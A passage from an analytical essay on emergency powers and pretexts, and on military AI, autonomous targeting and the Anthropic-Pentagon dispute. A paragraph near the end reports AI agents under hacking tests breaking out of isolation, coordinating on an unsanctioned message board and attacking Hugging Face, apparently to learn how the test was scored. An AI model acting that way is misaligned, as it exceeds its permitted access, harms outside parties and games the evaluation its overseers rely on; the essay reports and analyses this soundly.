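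### How much an announcement proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this incentive matters:

P(threat | announcement) = P(announcement | threat) × P(threat) ÷ P(announcement)

P(announcement) includes both true and false announcements. Suppose, for illustration, that a citizen puts the chance of a planned attack at 20 per cent and thinks the government would announce a real one 95 per cent of the time. The probability that an announced attack is real then depends on the false alarm rate, which is how often the government would announce an attack when nobody was planning one.

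| False alarm rate | Calculation | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.04) | about 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.40) | about 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.76) | 0.20 |

With a false alarm rate of 95 per cent, the citizen learns nothing from the announcement, because the government would be just as likely to make it if there were no threat. This hurts honest governments too. If people think the government would raise a false alarm half the time, they will put the probability of a real threat at only 0.32, even when the minister is telling the truth.

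A 0.32 probability that the threat exists could still justify guarding railway stations, since guards cost little and an attack would be terrible. The calculation covers only whether the threat exists, so even a probability of 0.83 would not justify jailing newspaper editors.

A second opinion can restore some of the lost credibility. Suppose opposition legislators see the secret evidence and would confirm 90 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of false ones. Their confirmation would raise the probability that the threat is real from 0.32 to about 0.81. But they have to judge independently, and their agreement adds much less if ministers choose which files they see. The justices in *Korematsu*, for example, never learned that other agencies had contradicted the army.

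Nobody knows a government's actual rate of false alarms. Its record is an imperfect guide because, when no attack comes, officials can say that their measures prevented it.

### What international law requires

Governments have agreed to some tests that do not depend on trusting the announcement. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights if it meets these conditions:

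- A public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the state has officially proclaimed it.
- The situation strictly requires each measure.
- The measures are consistent with the state's other international obligations.
- They do not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

A state may never suspend certain other rights, including the bans on torture and slavery.

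People can disagree widely about what "strictly requires" means. Human rights experts met at Siracusa in Sicily and agreed on a more detailed reading, which the United Nations circulated as *The Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984). Lawyers often use the principles, which are not themselves a treaty, to interpret one.

Under the Siracusa definition, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory, and it must endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. The authorities must assess each measure separately, and the experts ruled out exceptional measures where ordinary ones would be adequate. The suspension of rights must last no longer than the state needs to deal with the emergency. Meanwhile, the ordinary courts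 should still hear complaints about rights that no emergency can suspend.

The experts also put the burden of justification on the state. This matters most when the evidence is secret and a court cannot tell whether a measure is necessary, because without that rule the detainee would usually lose. These tests resemble Floyd's criteria for morally right securitization, but a court can apply most of them without deciding whether officials were sincere.

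### The Belmarsh judgment

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to deport foreigners it suspected of terrorism but could not lawfully send them to countries where they risked torture. That December, Parliament let the home secretary detain such people indefinitely without trial. Several were held in Belmarsh prison in London. To allow these detentions, Britain suspended the right to liberty under the Covenant and under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a very similar test of strict necessity.

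In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the detention power was incompatible with the European Convention. Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, some with misgivings, but they had not seen the secret evidence because the attorney general declined to ask them to read it. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected this claim of an emergency, writing that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

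The government lost because the judges found that the power did not fit the threat. It allowed the detention only of foreign nationals, but an official review had reported that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities over suspected international terrorism were British. The judges reasoned that if the government could manage the British suspects without locking them up, it had not shown that it needed to lock up the foreign ones. The detainees were also free to leave for any country that would take them, and one had gone to France. This was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be at liberty.

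The judges saw this mismatch by comparing what the government claimed about the danger with what it did about people who posed the same danger, which required no secret intelligence.

The Belmarsh detention power was a pretext in the broader sense, because the reason ministers gave for it did not justify its actual scope. It probably was not a cover for a hidden aim; ministers targeted foreigners because they had started from a real problem in immigration law.

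The ruling did not free anyone immediately, because British judges could declare the act incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews and answered the complaint about discrimination partly by extending restrictions to citizens as well as foreigners. That July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The attack supports the government's view of the danger, but because three of the four bombers were born in Britain, it also supports the judges' view that the government had aimed the power badly.

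### Four signs of a pretext

The legal tests and the Belmarsh reasoning suggest four signs that an outsider can look for. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets unrelated to the threat | Police use a law against foreign spies to arrest a strike leader | Officials have evidence against him that they cannot publish, or made a mistake |
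| Duration beyond the threat | The power remains years after the last attack | Officials fear that attacks would resume |
| Refusal of review | Ministers argue that no judge may examine their facts | A hearing could expose an informant |
| Rejection of narrower measures | The government ignores a law that meets the danger with more safeguards | The narrower measure is too slow or has already failed |

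A government that refuses review looks more suspicious if it also refuses a closed hearing, where judges could examine the evidence without exposing an informant. How long an emergency lasts is harder to interpret. Egypt renewed its state of emergency through a lull in attacks, and Taiwan ended martial law while Beijing still threatened it, but officials in both places could have honestly misjudged the danger.

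Rejecting a more limited power does not always mean that a leader wanted more power than he needed. President Truman seized the steel mills instead of using a 1947 law that let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. The union had already voluntarily postponed its strike for longer than that, and Truman thought it unfair to make the workers wait again.

In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published on the blog Notice & Comment, the law professor Elena Chachko proposes turning the search for narrower measures into a rule for judges, which she calls "authority-matching". When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, judges would check whether a more specific law normally governs the subject. If one does, they would presume that Congress did not intend the emergency law to override it. They would not need to work out the president's motives.

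A case about tariffs prompted Chachko's article. President Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for dealing with unusual foreign threats, although Congress had passed other tariff laws with caps and expiry dates. The Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2026. Chachko finds the same pattern in President Biden's plan to forgive student debt, which the Court also rejected. That plan relied on a law passed after 11 September to help people in military service.

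In *Trump's "Emergencies" Are Pretexts for Undermining the Constitution* (2025), excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that if illegal migration and drug smuggling amount to an invasion, the United States must be under invasion all the time. Officials using that definition could announce an invasion in any year they liked, so citizens would learn almost nothing from the announcement.

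None of the four signs is conclusive, partly because motives are often mixed. A minister may fear an enemy and also be glad to be rid of a critic. Honest governments also overreach, because the public tends to blame officials for failing to stop an attack but seldom for taking an unnecessary precaution. Several signs together make a stronger case for a pretext than one does, but they add less if they share a cause. For example, a security service that hides everything by habit will resist review and may also keep old powers, without planning to abuse them.

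Some signs of a pretext become visible only after the government has the power, such as using it against unrelated targets or keeping it too long. Others, such as refusing review or rejecting narrower measures, often appear in the first draft of the law, when legislators can still vote against it.

### Making the government ask again

Since outsiders may not be able to detect a pretext at the start, some reformers would make emergency powers expire unless others renew them. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or so while Congress met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Renewing it for another two months would take 60 per cent of the votes, the next renewal 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

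This lets a government act quickly in the first days, when nobody knows how serious the danger is, then requires it to persuade more of its opponents as time passes. Opposition legislators gain less from a false alarm than ministers do, so their agreement is better evidence that the danger continues. After about six months, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency.

Requiring a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed would not help much where one party holds nearly every seat, as Egypt's ruling party sometimes did. Opponents may also vote for renewal because they fear being blamed for the next attack. And a determined minority could block the renewal of powers that are still needed, or demand something unrelated in exchange for its votes.

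American law works in nearly the opposite way. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a declared emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that procedure unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and 34 senators can sustain the veto. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted 51 active national emergencies in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, concerning Iran, has lasted 47 years.

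In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin proposes reversing that default. He developed the plan with Joshua Braver, another law professor. According to EconoTimes, a declaration would lapse after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed new legislation, and actions under IEEPA would lapse after 30 or 60 days unless extended. Somin also wants judges to examine whether the threat exists, and writes in *Rethinking Conservative Approaches to Executive Power* (2026) that courts should "demand proof" instead of deferring to the president.

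Braver and Somin argue that reform needs both new legislation and judges who do not defer, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Each could compensate if the other failed, since a frightened legislature may renew any emergency power and a court may take months to rule.

In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, the former Justice Department official Mary McCord (2026) proposes similar changes for the use of soldiers at home. She calls for a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. A single statute would make it harder for a president who lost in court under one law to send troops under another.

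Reformers disagree about what role judges should play. In 2024 a group convened by the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers and scholars, drew up principles for changing the Insurrection Act, reproduced in Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*. The president would have to consult the state's governor before sending troops and report to Congress within 24 hours. The deployment would end within 30 days unless Congress renewed it. But the group advised against adding a provision for judicial review, because courts could probably already hear particular complaints and would defer heavily to the president's decision to invoke the act.

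In *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference*, Braver (2026) argues that Congress should end that deference. The Los Angeles deployment partly supports this view, since the judges stopped deferring only after the troops had left. The group's 30-day limit might have ended the deployment sooner if Congress had declined to renew it.

### When strict limits might fail

The main objection is that a real crisis may not fit the rules. Congress was not in session when the American Civil War began in April 1861, and Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without its approval. If he had waited, he might have lost Washington. He told Congress in July that he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not", and it ratified them the next month. Madison had warned of such breaches in *Federalist No. 41*.

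The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that open lawbreaking can be less harmful than stretching the law. Officials who admit they broke the law have to ask the public to forgive them, and ordinary law stays as it was. But this depends on the public being free to refuse, since a leader who has already jailed his critics will easily get forgiveness.

Fear of constraining the president has also shaped reform bills. A 2019 Senate bill would have made emergencies expire unless Congress approved them, but it exempted those that relied only on IEEPA, to preserve the president's flexibility over sanctions. The exemption would have covered all but three of the emergencies then in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

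Leaders can also get around a limit without breaking the law. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) compares Trump's response to the tariff ruling with that of Gretchen Whitmer, Michigan's Democratic governor, during the Covid-19 pandemic. When a court ended her emergency in October 2020, she complained that the virus "does not care about a legislative calendar", and within days her health department issued new restrictions under another law. The Mackinac Center is not neutral, because its legal arm had helped bring the case against her. Its comparison also treats every switch to another law as evasion. If the second law has tighter conditions, as Chachko points out the ordinary tariff laws do, moving the government onto it achieves much of the limit's purpose.

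Justice Jackson warned in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies the line to Trump's declarations. The drones over Pyongyang are an almost literal example, if the Korean courts are right about why Yoon sent them. Tight limits reduce this danger, because a leader has less reason to provoke an enemy if the power he would gain expires in two weeks and extending it requires his opponents' votes.

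The objection is stronger against some limits than others. A ban on sending troops until Congress votes could be disastrous if a city is already under attack. A deadline lets the president send them immediately and requires a vote only afterwards, when legislators have had time to find out whether the attack was real. The deadline could still fail if the attack kept legislators from meeting, so it needs a rule for that case, such as a short extension that ends once enough members can assemble.

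## Who appeals to machine-speed adversaries, and for what

Limits on emergency powers assume that people have time to decide. Some officials now argue that a future enemy could leave them no time. They claim that rivals will let machines choose targets or fire without a person's approval, and that a state which waits for people will lose because machines act faster.

The American military included much of this claim in its guide to choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 without telling the public. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military warns in the guide that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in artificial intelligence (AI) "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It says that people currently initiate actions, but it expects a move to "systems where AI initiates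 actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

If the claim about speed is true, monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval, because a person who has too little time to approve a shot may also have too little time to cancel it.

Engineers can test whether machines outpace people in a particular kind of fight, but the claim that rivals will remove people from the decision is a prediction about their choices, and officials seldom give evidence for it. Some evidence counts against that prediction. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that Washington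 and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. Each could therefore cite the other's preparations as a reason for its own, even if neither had wanted to start.

### Missiles, drones, networks and purchasing

The argument is most convincing in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds, and one three times as fast will arrive in about 28. A person might approve one shot in that time but probably not twenty. For decades, navies have used defensive guns that can fire automatically while an operator stands by to switch them off. These weapons shoot mostly at machines that are already on their way. Automated defences can still hit the wrong target, however. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing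 three airmen, after the system misidentified both aircraft as missiles.

In drone warfare, a broken radio link is often a bigger problem than speed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for preset types of military target without a person confirming the strike, and Russia reportedly uses its Lancet drones in a similar way, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. A drone that cannot receive orders needs some autonomy even against a slow enemy, so the use of such drones does not show that people are too slow. Ukraine is also an awkward example of a ruthless adversary, because Britain and the United States have armed it.

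Cyberattacks can spread through a network before anyone reads an alert. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to strengthen their AI-enabled defences (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Automatic defences usually block traffic or suspend an account. Officials can reverse either action within minutes, so a mistake is less serious than a mistaken missile launch, though cutting off a hospital's network could still kill people.

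Officials also use fast-moving rivals to argue for buying weapons with less delay. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued a memo meant to shorten the Pentagon's approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In September he had announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. Purchasing approvals determine which weapons an army has, so cutting them does not remove human approval for using force, but it can leave less time to find out whether people can control the weapons.

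### Britain's rule on human involvement

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. That wording is broad enough to allow a weapon that finds its own target within limits set by a person. In June 2025, a member of Parliament quoted the government's defence review, which warned that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that Britain would still keep to its legal obligations.

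Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026. In late May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, explained his view in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He said there must always be a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves the use of force, but that Britain must be able to remove that person from the loop when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the ...". He said some British missiles could already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them, and that his position did not contradict government policy.

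Carns was right that the change would be smaller than it sounds if such missiles are already in service. But if a rule has an exception for when the enemy breaks it, much depends on who decides that the exception applies. A minister deciding before a war can take legal advice and answer to Parliament, while an officer deciding during an attack may have no information except the machine's own report.

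On 30 June the UK government published a Defence Investment Plan with more than £5 billion for drones. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation website, reports that under the plan, at least some future weapons would make targeting decisions without a person authorizing each strike. Someone could still choose the area, time and kind of target beforehand.

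The British Army has already used software to speed up the steps before a strike. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes the head of the army, Sir Roly Walker, as saying that a system called Asgard had cut the targeting process from hours or days to "seconds or minutes". A person still approves the strikes. Drone Wars, which campaigns against armed drones, also cites a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human approval, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical views changed.

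Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government came to power later in 2026 and "doubled down" on military AI. Critics have focused on civilians and accountability. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, warned that removing people would strain the rules that protect civilians and assign responsibility. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to show that a machine made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

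### From the 2023 directive to Trump's memorandum

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden missile attacks from this review, and it does not cover cyber weapons.

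The directive has never required a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Requiring "appropriate" judgment has the advantage of letting the department set stricter requirements for a weapon used near civilians than for a gun defending a ship, but the department also decides what is appropriate.

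On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents and says that competitors meanwhile used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It names no competitor and gives no example. It also promises to keep the safeguards it says competitors neglected.

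| Subject | What NSPM-11 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties | Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | New kinds of surveillance that existing law allows |
| Chain of command | Autonomous weapons must respect it, and commanders remain accountable | Whether a person must approve each use of force |
| Suppliers | No company may be able to block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on | Which contractual limits a company may still ask for |
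| Directive 3000.09 | An update within 90 days, then yearly reviews | What the update will contain |

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a machine cannot hold a place in it. But a commander could still respect that chain by deploying a weapon that chooses its own targets and taking responsibility for the result. A chain of command also concentrates authority at the top, so respecting it adds no check on force. The civil liberties clauses are hard to enforce from outside because the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue over them.

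Readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service". But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), thinks the memorandum and the cybersecurity order are more cautious than Trump's earlier hands-off approach.

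The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the department does not seem to have published a new directive since. A 2023 law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so legislators could learn of a change before the public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should treat targeting software as part of the weapon. That would close a large gap, because a person who approves a target in a few seconds may be relying entirely on software that nobody reviewed as a weapon.

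### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American company Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

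The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation the government uses to protect its systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department formally applied the designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

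| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Whom the law covers** | Adversaries who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to disrupt or "manipulate" the technology |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| **Latest known position** | Still in effect after the September ruling | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in late November |

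The department's best argument is that an elected government should decide how to use lawful force, and a supplier should not be able to veto that decision. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). PJ Media, a conservative outlet, adds in *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the court record described Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. Thayer (2026),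 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case for the Pentagon while accepting that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve its concern. The department could have bought from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

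Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism because of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Like the Belmarsh judges, she tested the government's claim against its conduct. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while both limits were in force. Within days, it had threatened to treat the company first as essential to national security and then as a danger to it, and it kept negotiating for a contract afterwards.

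The two rulings seem to conflict over how much control Anthropic had, but both accounts can be true. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. The Washington majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model. A company can train a model to refuse some requests and still have no access to it after delivery. The department conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which makes it hard to explain why only Anthropic received the label, unless the dispute itself was the reason.

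Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In its rehearing petition, Anthropic complained that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. The law's words "any person" gave the majority some support. Still, the ruling lets officials respond to a contract dispute with a domestic company by using a tool associated with foreign sabotage.

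On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year.

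The Pentagon's public case was more about control than speed, but war still affected the litigation. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed Anthropic's financial loss against judicial interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

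A company that refuses to let its software fire weapons can act as a check on force, but voters did not choose the company, and it can change its terms. The check also fails if a competitor will do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

### An attack by an American company's agents

The clearest recent evidence of a machine-speed adversary comes from an American company, OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined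 the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

Nobody approved each step of the attack, and no person could have read all those messages in time to intervene. This supports the claim that software can act faster than people can review its actions. It gives less support to the conclusion that defenders must also give up human approval, since the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and people had time to make some decisions.

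The attack also shows how easily a government could blame the wrong enemy. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July, according to its report, that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that retaliated automatically during those four days might have struck a foreign state that had done nothing.

### Proposals to set limits in advance

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency happens. It cited a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Cato was mainly concerned with state governors. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private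 property.

Cato proposes that a governor should need objective findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. As in Somin's plan, the declaration would soon lapse without the legislature's approval, and each renewal would need new evidence and a new vote. Legislatures would also list which powers applied to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones. Independent findings would be hard to get quickly. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack ended, so a governor would need a way to act on preliminary evidence.

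Members of Congress have also proposed limits on military AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, describe steps senators took in the summer of 2026 to regulate and restrict how the Defense Department develops and uses it, but find that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. A separate Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. In October the Center for American Progress called for limits in the annual defence bill for 2027 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A law would bind the department more firmly than Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite on its own.

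### Whether anyone has asked for this at home

None of these public appeals is for machines to use force against a government's own citizens. Carns's remarks and the American targeting guide concern war. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its refusal to put that into a contract may stem from a principle about suppliers rather than a hidden plan.

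Some of the policies still reach agencies that operate domestically. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the military, the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of the FBI, and its push for faster adoption covers any agency with a national security role. But Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, so its requirement of human judgment does not apply to federal police or immigration officers. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex, which could contain instructions the public cannot see.

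## Whether machine speed could justify removing human approval for force against citizens

Officials who wanted machines to use force against citizens without a person's approval could build an argument from what they already say about foreign enemies:

1. Foreign adversaries act at machine speed.
2. Human approval takes too long to stop them.
3. The state must therefore remove human approval from its defences.
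4. The same weapons, software and commanders also serve at home.
5. The state must therefore remove human approval from force used at home.

The argument does not justify removing human approval for force against citizens, because the only reason it gives is speed and it includes no premise that citizens act at machine speed. Similarly, a fire engine may run a red light on its way to a fire but not on its way back, although the engine and the driver are the same. The argument also needs the premise that people at home can do serious harm faster than anyone can review a response, which is only occasionally true.

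### How far the argument works abroad

Missiles and some software act at machine speed. Most of what a hostile state does, such as massing troops, recruiting spies or paying a political party, is much slower. Speed is therefore a reason to automate only the response to fast attacks.

Whether human approval is too slow depends on what the person has to approve. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that automatic defences such as Israel's Iron Dome work within limits on their targets, area and hours of operation. An officer who switches on a ship's gun for an hour in an empty stretch of sea has in effect approved every shot at an incoming missile in advance. This works because almost anything flying at the ship at a missile's speed is a missile. Nobody can write a similar rule to identify in advance which people in a city square will threaten someone's life.

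Human judgment can also prevent a disaster. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for passing on such warnings, correctly decided it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that his decision was an act of disobedience, and ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for such disobedience. One correct guess does not prove that people judge warnings better than machines do. If Petrov had been wrong, Soviet leaders would have lost the few minutes they had to respond.

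A state may also be able to give itself more time to decide instead of removing human approval. During the Cold War, nuclear powers built forces that could survive a first strike and still retaliate, which made it less urgent to act on a warning. More time probably leads to better decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological change, cites Robert Kennedy's recollection of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He believed that American leaders would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

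Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to replace human operators anyway, because refusing a faster system could look irresponsible. They suggest that each state may be safer if its enemies also keep people in control. But they acknowledge that nobody can yet verify how an advanced AI model will behave, and software is harder to inspect than missiles. A government therefore cannot rely on a treaty to slow its rivals. This leaves a good case for automatic defence against a few kinds of attack. The next question is how many events at home resemble those attacks.

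### How many approvals fit in the time

If officials give approvals one at a time, they can give three during a 60-second missile warning if each takes 20 seconds, and 36 during a six-hour protest even if each takes 10 minutes.

Detecting the danger and carrying out the response also take time. If *T* is the time before the harm occurs, *d* is the time needed for detection and response, and *a* is the time each approval takes, the number of approvals that fit is:

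(*T* − *d*) ÷ *a*, rounded down

The following numbers are invented. The drone starts two kilometres from its target and flies at 20 metres a second.

| Event | Time before harm | Detection and response | Time per approval | Approvals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 60 seconds | 35 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 |
| Drone launched nearby | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 |
| Fast cyberattack | 5 seconds | 1 second | 20 seconds | 0 |
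| Protest | 6 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 24 |

With 24 approvals available, a police commander, a lawyer, the mayor and a judge could each review the plan several times. The calculation understates how much review is possible, because several people can look at the same plan at once.

Policing rules also deliberately slow officers down. General Comment 37 (2020), a United Nations committee's interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly, normally requires officers to try non-violent means and give a warning before they use force. Only an authorized official may order a peaceful crowd to disperse, and people must have a chance to leave before police use tear gas. A machine that skipped these steps to save time would remove the protection they give.

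A man at a protest might pull out a gun and leave an officer one second to react. Police rules already let that officer decide alone, so one person still approves the use of force. A machine might react faster, but it has less need to, because it has no life to defend and can wait to see whether the man puts the gun down. This argument is weaker if he is aiming at someone else. Even then, the danger justifies helping an officer react, perhaps with a machine that shields the victim, rather than giving machines general permission to shoot people in crowds.

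Under the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37, fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on people at an assembly "must never be used" to police it. While the Committee was drafting this sentence, one member said he was unsure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous. Governments could exploit that uncertainty. The ban also covers only lethal force, so a drone that decided by itself when to release tear gas would be prohibited only if it broke another rule, such as the duty to warn.

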